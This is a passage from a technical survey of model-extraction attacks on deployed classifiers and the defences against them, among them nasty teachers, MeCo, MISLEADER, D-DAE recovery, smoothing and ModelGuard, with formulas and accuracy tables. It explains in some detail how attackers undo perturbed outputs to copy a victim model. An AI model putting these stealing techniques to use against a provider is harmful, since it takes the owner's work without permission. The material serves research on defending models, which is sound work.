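A defence with both properties would provably protect models that are hard to learn from random examples, since an attacker would have to behave like an honest client and would then learn too little. The theorem concerns models that can be computed by a polynomial-size decision tree, one whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input bits. For such a model, no efficient observational defence that meets even a basic form of completeness can be sound, unless LPN is easier than cryptographers believe. The theorem relies on the subexponential LPN assumption, which is roughly that solving LPN takes time that grows like $2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c>0$.

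The reason is short once covert learning exists. Suppose an honest client sends random inputs and the defence $M$ accepts that client with probability at least $1-\delta$. The attacker runs a covert learner, whose queries no efficient program can tell from random ones. $M$ is an efficient program, so

$$\Pr[M\text{ accepts the attacker}]\;\ge\;1-\delta-\text{a negligible amount}.$$

If $M$ rejected the attacker noticeably more often, it would be distinguishing masked queries from random ones and could be used to break LPN. The attacker therefore stays connected and copies the model, without needing to know how $M$ works or react to it. Pooling queries from all accounts doesn't help the provider either, because the masked queries look random even when combined.

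The theorem assumes that honest inputs are random bits, but no customer of an image service sends random pixels. Karchmer extended the covert learner to independent but biased bits, though only for models that depend on about $\log n$ of them. The pixels of a photograph are strongly dependent, so neither result rules out a detector for an attacker's carefully chosen photographs.

Attackers hardly need to disguise their queries to an image classifier, though. The victim model learned from ordinary labelled pictures, so an attacker with enough pictures of the same kind can send them openly and train on the answers. Covert learning matters for models that an attacker could not learn from ordinary queries.

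The theorem also doesn't cover defences that alter every answer. MAD, gradient redirection and simple rounding don't need to tell attackers from customers, so an attacker gains nothing by looking like a customer, but these defences degrade customers' answers as well as the attacker's copy. Canetti and Karchmer do give a learner some protection against false answers. If it has a few correctly labelled examples, it can mix disguised test questions among its real ones, and a provider who cannot tell them apart will eventually answer a test question falsely. The learner then knows to stop, so it avoids a bad copy but still doesn't have a good one.

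The theorem also does not cover price. A polynomial number of queries can still cost more than an attacker can afford, and a provider can raise its price for everyone without having to detect anything.

### Does an attacker with the right data need to steal?

Defenders can still argue that an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data has little reason to steal. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) quantified this argument by giving attackers different shares of the victim's own training inputs, without the labels, and measuring the performance of copies trained on the victim's answers.

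| Share of training inputs | Copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier | Copy of a text classifier (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| The victim itself | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Adding queries from other sources improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker held 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker held half of them. Shafran and colleagues then made the victim return plausible but false answers to queries on which it had low confidence, much as Adaptive Misinformation does. The copies' accuracy fell to about what the in-distribution pictures alone would have given, or lower. The defence worked less well on text because some of the unrelated sentences resembled the task too closely.

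Shafran and colleagues also compared copies trained on the victim's probabilities, on its labels alone and on the dataset's true labels. All three kinds were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim is just a source of labels for such an attacker, and that the threat is often exaggerated. This may hold less well for tasks with many classes, since a copy trained on the probabilities that Orekondy and colleagues' 256-class victim gave for its own training pictures outperformed that victim.

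The economic part of the reply depends on the prices of labelling and queries. Shafran and colleagues estimate that having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures costs $2,000 to $2,400. The data-free attack uses 20 million queries, so it would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At real query prices it costs at least $20,000, so hiring labellers would be cheaper for this attacker.

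An attacker who holds half the training pictures may get nothing but labels from the victim, but those labels are much cheaper than human ones. Paying people to label 25,000 pictures at Amazon's rate of $0.04 each costs $1,000, while sending the pictures to the victim costs $25 to $50 at $1 to $2 per thousand queries.

Both sides agree that detection cannot stop an attacker with in-distribution data. Shafran and colleagues write that no defence can without also spoiling the answers that customers pay for. They disagree with Atli and colleagues about whether the attacker gains enough to bother, which depends on what part of the work is expensive. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data, where labelling needs an expert. In Yao and colleagues' tests, an attacker with skin-lesion photographs from another public collection made a copy that had the right diagnosis among its top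 three guesses 94.9% of the time.

The reply is weaker still for language models that write out their reasoning. The measurements in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* cover classifiers, which return only a label or a list of probabilities. An attacker can collect thousands of mathematics problems for almost nothing, and they look exactly like what a customer would ask. Worked solutions to those problems are expensive, but a model that shows its reasoning supplies one with every answer.

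## 2021–2025: Training a model whose answers teach poorly

If an attacker's queries look like a customer's, the provider has to give both the same kind of answer. One defence is to retrain the victim model so that its answers stay correct but a copy trained on them learns little. Most of the extra work happens once, during training, rather than at every query, as it does with MAD and gradient redirection.

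### The nasty teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, called such a model a nasty teacher. They start with an ordinary victim $V$, freeze its weights, and train a second network $N$ of the same architecture on the same pictures:

$$\min_{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log N_y(x)\;-\;\omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(N^{(\tau)}(x)\,\big\Vert\,V^{(\tau)}(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps $N$ accurate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the answers of $N$ away from those of $V$, and $\omega$ sets how strongly. The superscript $(\tau)$ means that the probabilities have been softened, with each one raised to the power $1/\tau$ and the list rescaled to sum to 1. With a "temperature" $\tau$ of 4, the running example's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10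 become 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26. People who distil models commonly soften answers this way because it gives the less likely classes more influence on the copy.

The network moves away from $V$ mostly by changing the other classes, because changing the top class would increase the first term. Ma and colleagues found that the normal victim's softened answers had one peak, while the nasty one's had several. A cat picture might now get (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) for "cat", "fox" and "dog".

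On CIFAR-100, the victim's accuracy fell only from 77.44% to 77.42%. A copy with the small ShuffleNetV2 architecture reached 74.2% learning from the normal victim and 64.5% learning from the nasty one. A MobileNetV2 copy fell from 73.1% to 3.5%, so its training had collapsed. A larger copy, with the victim's ResNet-18 architecture, lost only four points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more varied images, the victims lost 1.0 to 2.6 points.

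Unusually, these attackers held the victim's entire training set with the true labels, and used the victim's answers as extra information. The ShuffleNetV2 network would have reached 71.2% without the victim, so learning from the nasty victim's answers made it worse. This deters an attacker who already has labels, but it does less to deter one who wants the victim to supply them, because the nasty victim's top class is right about as often as before.

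### Learning from a nasty teacher

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, found two ways to recover most of what the copies had lost. The simpler attack, High-Temperature Composition (HTC), softens the victim's answer far more than usual and then mixes it with the true label. At a temperature of 50, the nasty answer (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) becomes (0.342, 0.316, 0.342). Mixing nine parts of that with one part of the true label, "cat", gives (0.41, 0.28, 0.31). The false peak at "dog" has almost disappeared, and "cat" is clearly highest again. Ma and colleagues had tried temperatures up to 20 and found that higher ones generally made the copy worse, but they used ordinary distillation, which also softens the copy's answers, whereas HTC softens only the victim's.

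The other attack, Sequence of Contrastive Models (SCM), uses the defender's own training loss to undo the defence. The attacker trains a network to be accurate and to disagree with the nasty victim, then another to disagree with that one, and so on, using up to four models. Each model's answers have false peaks in different places. Averaging the answers weakens these peaks and keeps the similarities between classes that all the models share. On CIFAR-100, the averaged answers were much closer to the original victim's than the nasty victim's were, with a KL divergence of 5.8 instead of 14.6.

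The table gives the accuracy of copies of a ResNet-18 victim.

| Data and copy | No victim | Normal victim | Nasty victim | Nasty, HTC | Nasty, SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 31.7% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.9% | 72.8% | 3.2% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 55.7% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 56.3% | 61.0% |

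In every row, both attacks produced more accurate copies than training without the victim, so the nasty teacher's answers were useful for training again. HTC also worked without true labels, raising the accuracy of a ShuffleNetV2 copy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 74.2%. For an attacker with no pictures, it raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 copy of the CIFAR-10 victim from 41.8% to 53.0%, still far below what attackers with pictures obtained.

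Jandial and colleagues also proposed deploying one of the intermediate SCM models as a stronger defence. A ShuffleNetV2 copy trained from it by ordinary distillation reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.7% with the first nasty teacher. The defence lowered the victim's own accuracy by about two points.

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) later applied a stricter test in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*. They call a model distillable if any distillation method produces a copy that beats the same network trained on the true labels with label smoothing, which makes the labels slightly less certain. They tried seven methods against MAD, the nasty teacher and five other ways of protecting or training a victim. All seven victims were distillable in every pairing of victim and copy, but the margins were small. The best copies of nasty teachers on CIFAR-100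 beat the baseline by 0.1 to 1.5 points, and because the test takes the best result from seven methods, some of the smallest wins may be chance.

Ye and colleagues then trained a victim that passed their test. Their method adds a penalty for differences between the victim's answers to pictures of the same class:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x)\,\Vert\,\bar V_y\big)\big],$$

where $\bar V_y$ is the average answer for class $y$. The full method applies the penalty at whichever temperature makes it largest. Ideally, every cat picture gets the same answer, close to (1, 0, 0), and the probabilities tell a copy nothing that the label doesn't.

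A model can be classed as "undistillable" even though a thief can train a copy that is almost as accurate. Ye and colleagues' ResNet-50 victim was 78.72% accurate on CIFAR-100, and the best ResNet-18 copy reached 78.64%. The victim was classed as undistillable because a ResNet-18 trained on the labels alone reached 78.76%. The defence protects a model about as well as returning only the top class would, and honest customers lose the same information.

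### MeCo: perturbing the query

A data-free attacker improves the image generator by querying slightly altered images and estimating the slope of the loss from the answers. *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes MeCo, which adds a small random change to every query before the victim processes it, to spoil these estimates. Suppose a step of 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, a slope of 2. If the random changes to the two queries raise the difference by another 0.01, the attacker calculates a slope of 12 and moves the generator in a poor direction.

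Plain random noise would also spoil customers' answers. MeCo therefore trains a small network $h$, the perturbation generator, which takes the picture $x$ and fresh random noise $\epsilon$ and produces a change suited to that picture. It trains $h$ together with the victim:

$$\min_{V,\,h}\;\max_{\mu\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\Vert\mu_0)\le\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[L\big(V(x+h(x,\epsilon)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

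subject to a limit on the average total change in the answers, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V(x+h(x,\epsilon))-V(x)\rVert_1$. Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the training pictures, and $\mu$ can be any distribution within a distance $\beta$ of it. The victim has to do well on the worst of these, which is why the method goes by the name of distributionally robust optimisation. The aim is to keep the service accurate for customers whose pictures differ somewhat from the training set.

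Each training step shifts a batch of pictures slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while a repelling term keeps them from becoming alike. The step then adds the random perturbation and updates both networks. Without these worst-case pictures, the victim's accuracy would have been more than five points lower.

The training makes the victim tolerate the perturbation on pictures near its training data, but nothing in the objective rewards harm to a copy. Any damage to a copy comes from pictures farther away, where the answers can change more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MeCo weakens as the attacker's queries get closer to the training data. MeCo uses no detector or outlier reference data, but it still depends on the queries differing from the training data.

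MeCo reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 copy of the CIFAR-10 victim from 87.4% to 51.7% when a data-free attacker trained the copy on the victim's probabilities. MAD and gradient redirection, each allowed to change the probabilities by a total of 1, reduced it only to 78.1% and 79.3%. MeCo lowered the victim's own accuracy from 94.9% to 94.2% and changed customers' probabilities by an average of only 0.10, or 0.31 on CIFAR-100. It ran 17 to 172 times as fast as the other two defences because it doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each query, but training took 1.3 times as much computation.

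An attacker could avoid much of this defence by using only the predicted labels. A separate data-free attack, designed for services that return only the top class, produced a copy of the MeCo victim with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without the defence. It also used 8 million queries instead of 20 million. Wang and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers, one who added random changes to the queries and one who discarded the probabilities but kept the original attack. Their ResNet-18 copies reached only 25.8% and 41.2% accuracy. These two results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who can switch to the label-only attack.

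*D-ADD* tested MeCo independently and found weaker protection. The attacker knew the victim's architecture, and the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 77.3% when the victim returned probabilities and from 89.0% to 80.5% when it returned only labels. On handwritten digits, MeCo had no effect on the label-only copy, which scored 98.4%. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) also found weak protection from two older defences, one that perturbs inputs and one that perturbs outputs. Protected and unprotected victims gave the same output for about 99% of the data, and in most cases the copies lost no more than 1% accuracy.

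Because the noise is fresh for each query, an attacker could also send each image many times and average the answers, the method that defeated random label flipping in 2019. The average would still differ from the unperturbed answer, but it would vary less than single answers do, so the attacker could measure the slopes again with more queries.

*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to MeCo, also aims to hide the victim's architecture and to spend less computation on attackers' queries than on customers'. Its network can return an answer from an early layer, which adds uncertainty to what the attacker receives.

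### MISLEADER: dropping the unfamiliar query

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025) aims to defend a model without assuming that attackers' queries are out-of-distribution. It accepts that this assumption was once reasonable, because companies keep their training data confidential, but argues that large models now learn from vast and varied public collections, and an attacker can gather equally broad data for the same task. *Attackers Can Do Better* reaches the related conclusion that a monitor should not flag pictures from the victim's own field, because honest users send them too.

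The defender keeps the original victim $V$ private and trains a new model $D$ to answer the queries. In training, $D$ plays against a stand-in model $C$:

$$\min_{D}\;\max_{C}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_V}\,L\big(V(x),D(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\,L\big(C(x),D(x)\big)\Big].$$

$D_V$ is the distribution of the victim's own inputs, and $D_A$ is that of the attacker's queries. The stand-in appears only in the second term, behind a minus sign, so its optimum is to agree with $D$ as closely as possible. The defended model $D$ has to agree with $V$ on the training pictures while remaining hard for the stand-in to match. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0.001 and 0.1, which puts most of the emphasis on honest customers.

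The defender doesn't know $D_A$, so MISLEADER replaces it with training pictures altered by random cropping, mirroring, geometric distortion, colour changes and conversion to grey. The defender first trains the stand-in for several steps on $D$'s answers to these pictures. It then trains $D$ for one step to bring its answers closer to $V$'s on the original pictures and further from the stand-in's on the altered ones, and the cycle repeats. The loss for $D$ also uses the true labels to keep $D$ accurate.

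Copies do best when their architecture matches the victim's, so MISLEADER trains three defended models with different architectures (ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121), each against a stand-in for the attacker's copy that has the same architecture. The service averages the three models' probabilities, whereas in the earlier Ensemble of Diverse Models only one model answered each query. Averaging leaves an attacker with no single architecture to match, but the provider has to run three networks for every answer.

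### What the bounds guarantee

Two theorems accompany the method. One concerns the difference between how well the defence seems to work on $n$ training pictures and how well it works on the whole distribution they came from. Write $\hat R$ and $R$ for the best values of the objective in the two cases. If no single loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|R-\hat R|\;\le\;2B\,\mathfrak{R}_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

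With 50,000 pictures and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about $0.005B$, which is negligible. The other term contains the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$, a measure of how well the networks could fit random signs attached to the pictures. It can be large for flexible networks, and *MISLEADER* gives no value for it. Even a tight bound would only show that the objective measured in training is close to the true one, not that copies perform poorly. The proof also assumes that the attacker's queries follow the same distribution as the training data, whereas the training procedure uses altered pictures.

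The other theorem is about a data-free attacker, whose generated images follow a distribution $D_G$. It compares the copy's average disagreement with the victim on real inputs and on generated ones:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_V}[L(V,C)]-\mathbb{E}_{D_G}[L(V,C)]\,\big|\;\le\;2\rho\,\ell\;W_1(D_V,D_G).$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\ell$ limit how fast the loss and the two networks can change, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance the images of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. *MISLEADER* takes this bound as an intuitive reason to push the two distributions apart. But because it is an upper bound, a greater distance allows the copy to do worse on real inputs without forcing it to.

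### Copies trained on MISLEADER's answers

The defended service was slightly more accurate than the undefended victim (95.5% versus 94.9% on CIFAR-10, and 78.2% versus 76.7% on CIFAR-100) because averaging several models usually improves predictions. The table shows what data-free attackers obtained.

| Victim, and what the attacker used | Copy's architecture | No defence | MeCo | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
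| CIFAR-10, probabilities | ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | DenseNet-121 | 73.9% | 61.4% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10, labels | ResNet-18 | 84.7% | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, labels | DenseNet-121 | 68.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilities | ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 29.6% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100, labels | ResNet-18 | 72.6% | 59.3% | 55.8% |

The figures for the undefended victim and for MeCo match those of Wang and colleagues to the last decimal, so the comparison probably reuses their results. If so, it reflects the favourable conditions in which MeCo did much better than in the *D-ADD* test.

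MISLEADER had the lowest copy accuracy in eleven of its twelve CIFAR comparisons with data-free attackers, but it had large effects only on attackers who use probabilities. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ResNet-18 copy's accuracy by 47 points when the attacker used probabilities and by 14 when the attacker used labels. The label attack also needed fewer queries, 8 million against 20 million on CIFAR-10 and 10 million against 200 million on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it gave the better copy even when there was no defence. A sensible attacker would therefore use labels, and would still get a copy of the CIFAR-10 service with 71.0% accuracy.

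Against Knockoff Nets, MISLEADER lowered the copy's accuracy from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100. On handwritten digits, it lowered the accuracy of a data-free copy from 98.8% to 11.8%, close to random guessing.

None of these attackers queried with the victim's own kind of data, although *MISLEADER* opens its argument with that case. The case is hard for the method because, if $D_A$ equals $D_V$, the objective trains $D$ to agree with the victim on the same pictures that the attacker sends. On CIFAR-10, the attacker then gets labels that are right about 95% of the time, and Shafran and colleagues had shown how good a copy such labels can produce.

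MISLEADER therefore replaces the assumption that attackers send strange pictures with the assumption that distorted training pictures are a fair sample of what they send, and that customers send pictures closer to the originals. But a customer's photograph may well be off-centre or badly coloured. The more the defence misleads copies with its answers to such pictures, the more it risks misleading that customer, and accuracy on a standard test set wouldn't reveal the problem.

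### Who can retrain the model

All of these methods need the training data, and all put a different model into service from the one the provider started with.

| Method | Data needed | What goes into service | Guess about the attacker's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher | Training pictures and labels | A new network | None |
| MeCo | Training pictures and labels | The retrained victim and a perturbation generator | None |
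| MISLEADER | Training pictures and labels | Three new networks | A stand-in with the same architecture as each network |

A company that sells a model it trained itself has the weights, the data and the right to change both. Its obstacle is the burden of retraining. *D-ADD* describes retraining models already in service as a large overhead and a bottleneck for deployment. MISLEADER needs three training runs, each with a stand-in alongside, and has been evaluated only on small images. The company would also have to repeat any safety or quality checks it did on the old model.

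A platform that hosts a customer's model has the weights but may be unable to retrain the model, either because the customer never uploaded the training data or because the customer doesn't allow changes to the model. The platform can still round the answers or return only labels, since neither requires retraining.

A business that resells another company's model through an interface doesn't have the weights. In principle it could use MISLEADER, which needs only the original model's answers to the training pictures. But it would have to get those pictures and then train new models on that model's answers, which is what the defence is meant to prevent.

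DOGe, a defence from 2025, extends this approach to language models by retraining them so that their answers teach poorly. Developers of language models usually have the weights and the data, but they have to protect whole texts rather than lists of probabilities.

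## 2022–2024: Attackers who reconstruct the original answers

An attacker who trains on the top class alone avoids the false information in altered probabilities, but also gives up the true information. Attackers later found that they could do better by reconstructing the original probabilities.

Suppose the animal classifier applies a fixed rule to every answer. Each class keeps 60% of its probability and passes 40% to another class: cat to dog, dog to fox, and fox to cat. The true answer (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) then becomes

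$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde y_{\text{cat}}&=0.6\times 0.70+0.4\times 0.20=0.50,\\
\tilde y_{\text{fox}}&=0.6\times 0.20+0.4\times 0.10=0.16,\\
\tilde y_{\text{dog}}&=0.6\times 0.10+0.4\times 0.70=0.34.
\end{aligned}$$

"Cat" still comes first and the total change is 0.48, but a copy trained on this answer learns that the animal looks more like a dog than a fox. An attacker who knows the rule has three linear equations with three unknowns. Solving them for cat gives

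$$y_{\text{cat}}=\frac{0.36\,\tilde y_{\text{cat}}-0.24\,\tilde y_{\text{fox}}+0.16\,\tilde y_{\text{dog}}}{0.28}=0.70,$$

and the same formula with the classes rotated gives 0.20 for fox and 0.10 for dog. The defence has then achieved nothing, while honest customers who read the probabilities still get the wrong ones.

Real defences are harder to invert on paper. MAD, the method from *Prediction Poisoning*, solves an optimisation problem for every answer, so there is no short formula to reverse. But the attacker can run MAD too. They train a few models $f_1,\dots,f_S$ of their own, for which they know the clean answers, and apply the suspected defence $p$ to those answers. This gives as many pairs of clean and altered answers as they like, and they train a network $r$ to undo the change:

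$$\min_r\;\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{x} L\Big(f_i(x),\; r\big(p(f_i(x))\big)\Big).$$

The attackers then pass the victim's answers through $r$ and train the copy on the results. When two clean answers lead to the same altered one, as can happen with the reverse sigmoid, $r$ cannot determine which was the original, but it can still learn which is more common.

### D-DAE

Lee and colleagues had tried this kind of reversal on their own defence in 2018, with little success. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a fuller attack. The attack starts by identifying which defence the service uses, so it works even when the attacker doesn't know this beforehand.

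The identification step relies on altered answers having a different distribution from unaltered ones. Under the 60/40 rule, for example, no probability can exceed 0.60. An ordinary classifier often gives one class a probability near 1, so a long run of answers that never pass 0.60 would reveal the rule. D-DAE learns such differences with meta-learning, a technique that trains on many related tasks to handle a new one. D-DAE then restores the answers with a generative model.

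*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024), a later journal article, tests the attack on five datasets and four defences. Recovery improved the copies' accuracy by up to 82.42%. The article also reports promising results against unknown defences in services hosted by Microsoft Azure and Face++.

It is hard to judge the usual gain from a maximum. Tang and colleagues built their own version of D-DAE for the ModelGuard tests, leaving out the identification step because their attacker already knew the defence. They trained 20 small models on a sample of the attacker's pictures, generated a million pairs and used a three-layer network to recover the original answers. The table shows the accuracy of Knockoff Nets copies trained on the answers as received, then on the recovered answers.

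| Victim | No defence | Reverse sigmoid | MAD | Adaptive Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 classes of object | 83.0% | 76.9% → 80.8% | 66.2% → 80.2% | 76.2% → 77.4% |
| Birds | 71.3% | 57.7% → 61.4% | 49.9% → 60.9% | 52.1% → 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 62.8% → 63.6% | 59.4% → 63.1% | 63.5% → 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 84.9% → 85.6% | 83.6% → 84.8% | 82.8% → 77.3% |

Recovery worked best against MAD. On the object classifier, it regained 14 of the 17 points of accuracy the defence had removed. On birds, the copy trained on recovered probabilities was 12 points more accurate than one trained on labels alone.

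Against Adaptive Misinformation, trying to recover the original answers made three of the four copies worse. The defence's false answers come from a different network, so they probably contain too little of the original answers to reconstruct them. No attack that a real attacker could carry out gained more than two points over training on the answers as received.

### The smoothing attack

Attackers can also recover the original answers without a model of the defence, by sending several altered versions of each picture and averaging the answers. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) introduced this method as "smooth retraining" in *SoK*, a survey and test of watermarks for image classifiers.

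The attack was designed with DAWN in mind, a watermark that returns false labels for some queries and records them so that the owner can later check whether a suspected copy repeats them. A false label attached to one picture of a cat may not apply to a mirrored or slightly cropped version. If two versions get "cat" and one gets "dog", the averaged label is 0.67 for "cat" and 0.33 for "dog", and the copy mostly learns "cat".

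This works well against DAWN. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a CIFAR-10 service protected by DAWN and checked how often each copy gave the watermark's answer. The rate was 49.1% for an ordinary Knockoff Nets copy and 6.5% for a smoothed one. Both copies were about 85% accurate.

Averaging can't remove a distortion that is the same for every version of a picture. Under the 60/40 rule, the answers for three similar cat pictures all shift probability from cat to dog, so their average does too. In Tang and colleagues' tests, smoothing with three versions per picture changed the accuracy of copies made under MAD by about two points at most, and copies trained on birds became less accurate.

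The attack was more useful against a service that returned only labels, where it raised the copy's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.8% on objects, from 49.1% to 53.3% on birds and from 55.5% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100. This is probably because averaging labels produces probabilities again. If a picture gets "cat" twice and "fox" once, the attacker learns that it lies near the border between the two. The attack needs three times as many queries.

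An attacker can average out fresh random noise by repeating a query, as with random label flipping. Tang and colleagues therefore leave randomised defences out of their analysis and treat the average answer $\mathbb{E}[p(y)]$ as the output of a fixed rule.

### ModelGuard's attacker

ModelGuard assumes an attacker who knows the defence in full and can run it on any answer. The attacker also knows the victim model's architecture, has images from a similar domain and can send unlimited queries. The defender chooses how to alter the answers without knowing which recovery method $r$ the attacker will use.

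The served answers must meet the same constraints as in MAD-argmax, including that the top class stays the same and the total change stays within the utility budget $\varepsilon$. Tang and colleagues derived two defences from this set-up, each with a different assumption about $r$.

ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker hardly changes the answers before training on them. It looks for the answer that would give such a copy the highest loss, and simplifies the problem to

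$$\min_{\tilde y}\;\sum_k \tilde y_k\log y_k ,$$

subject to the constraints. This objective is linear, and it moves probability towards the classes that the victim considers least likely. With a budget of 0.58, the running example becomes (0.41, 0.20, 0.39). Gradient redirection gave the same answer for this picture, but ModelGuard-W doesn't need a stand-in model to find it.

ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible recovery. If an attacker wants the smallest average squared error, the best guess is the average of all the true answers that could have produced the served one, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call this the Bayes estimator. The defence therefore has to ensure that many different true answers lead to the same served answer. Information theory puts a limit on how well any recovery can do. For $N$ queries and $K$ classes, with $Y$ for the true answers and $\tilde Y$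 for the served ones,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert r(\tilde Y)-Y\big\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{NK}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NK}\,h(Y\mid\tilde Y)\Big).$$

Here $h(Y\mid\tilde Y)$ is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true answers remain to someone who has seen the served ones. Raising it raises the attacker's minimum error. The bound applies to the recovered probabilities, not to the copy's accuracy. Since the defence never changes the top class, an attacker can always train on the top class.

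### Serving the same answer to many pictures

ModelGuard-S raises the entropy within the budget by grouping similar answers and serving one answer for each group. It keeps an ordered list of stored answers for each top class. For each new answer, the service searches the list for that answer's top class in order and returns the first stored answer within the budget. If there is none, it returns the new answer unchanged and adds it to the end of the list.

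Suppose the budget is 0.40 and the first cat picture has the answer (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which the service stores. A second picture has the true answer (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), which differs from the stored answer by 0.30, so the customer receives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). A third, with (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), also differs by 0.30 and gets the same reply. Even an attacker who knows the method perfectly can't tell the three apart. If these three true answers are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the best guess for each picture is their average, (0.70, 0.13, 0.17), which mostly hides the second animal's resemblance to a dog.

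Returning the closest stored answer instead of the first match leaks information, although it would seem to serve customers better. As the list grows, the reply to a given picture can change from one stored answer to another, and an attacker who repeats the query learns that the true answer lies near the border between the two groups. When Tang and colleagues sent 50,000 queries twice to this variant, between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the victim. For the CIFAR-10 answers that changed, averaging the two replies reduced the mean recovery error from 0.46 to 0.25. The first-match rule avoids this leak because it always gives the same reply for the same true answer.

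### ModelGuard's results

An exact Bayes attack would need a table of every possible true answer and its altered version, which is too large to build. Tang and colleagues built a partial table from 20 random variations on each of the victim's 50,000 true answers. A real attacker wouldn't have those answers. They reply that the variations are widely scattered and that the attacker isn't told which answer belongs to which picture, but using the true answers still gives the attack a considerable advantage.

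With that help, it undid the older defences almost completely. The copy of the bird classifier reached 71.2% accuracy under MAD, 71.4% under the reverse sigmoid and 71.6% under Adaptive Misinformation, compared with 71.3% without any defence. The Adaptive Misinformation result is probably the least realistic, given how badly D-DAE did against the same defence.

The next table compares ModelGuard with a service that returns only labels. The budget was 1. "As received" means the attacker trained on the returned probabilities without trying to recover the original ones, and "strongest" is the most accurate copy from any of the attacks tested.

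| Victim | No defence, strongest | ModelGuard-W, as received | ModelGuard-W, strongest | ModelGuard-S, as received | ModelGuard-S, strongest | Labels only, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 classes of object | 83.0% | 56.0% | 80.8% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| Birds | 71.3% | 32.1% | 67.7% | 53.0% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 53.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 75.1% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

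ModelGuard-W looks much stronger than ModelGuard-S against attackers who don't try to recover the original answers, but on the bird dataset, recovery more than doubled the copy's accuracy. ModelGuard-S gives less protection when there is no recovery, but the strongest attack raises the copy's accuracy by at most about three and a half points. On CIFAR-10 no defence helped much, because labels for ten classes are enough to train a good copy.

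ModelGuard-S protects the victim about as well as returning only labels does, but customers still receive usable probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested one use of these probabilities, flagging an input as strange when its top probability is low. This detector kept an AUROC of at least 0.8 up to a budget of 0.75, compared with 0.5, or chance, when only labels are returned. The results in the table used a larger budget of 1, at which the service could report a probability of 0.95 for "cat" as 0.45. ModelGuard-S adds very little to the response time, while ModelGuard-W slows the service noticeably because it solves an optimisation problem for every answer.

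### Noise transition matrices

The 60/40 rule is a small noise transition matrix, a table giving the share of each class's probability that moves to each of the other classes. *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning such a matrix $T$ and multiplying every answer by it, so that the service returns $V(x)\,T$. Answering a query this way takes far less computation than with MAD, because all the optimisation happens in advance. Training alternates between updating a stand-in copy on the altered answers and updating the matrix to make the stand-in worse while keeping the victim's top class likely.

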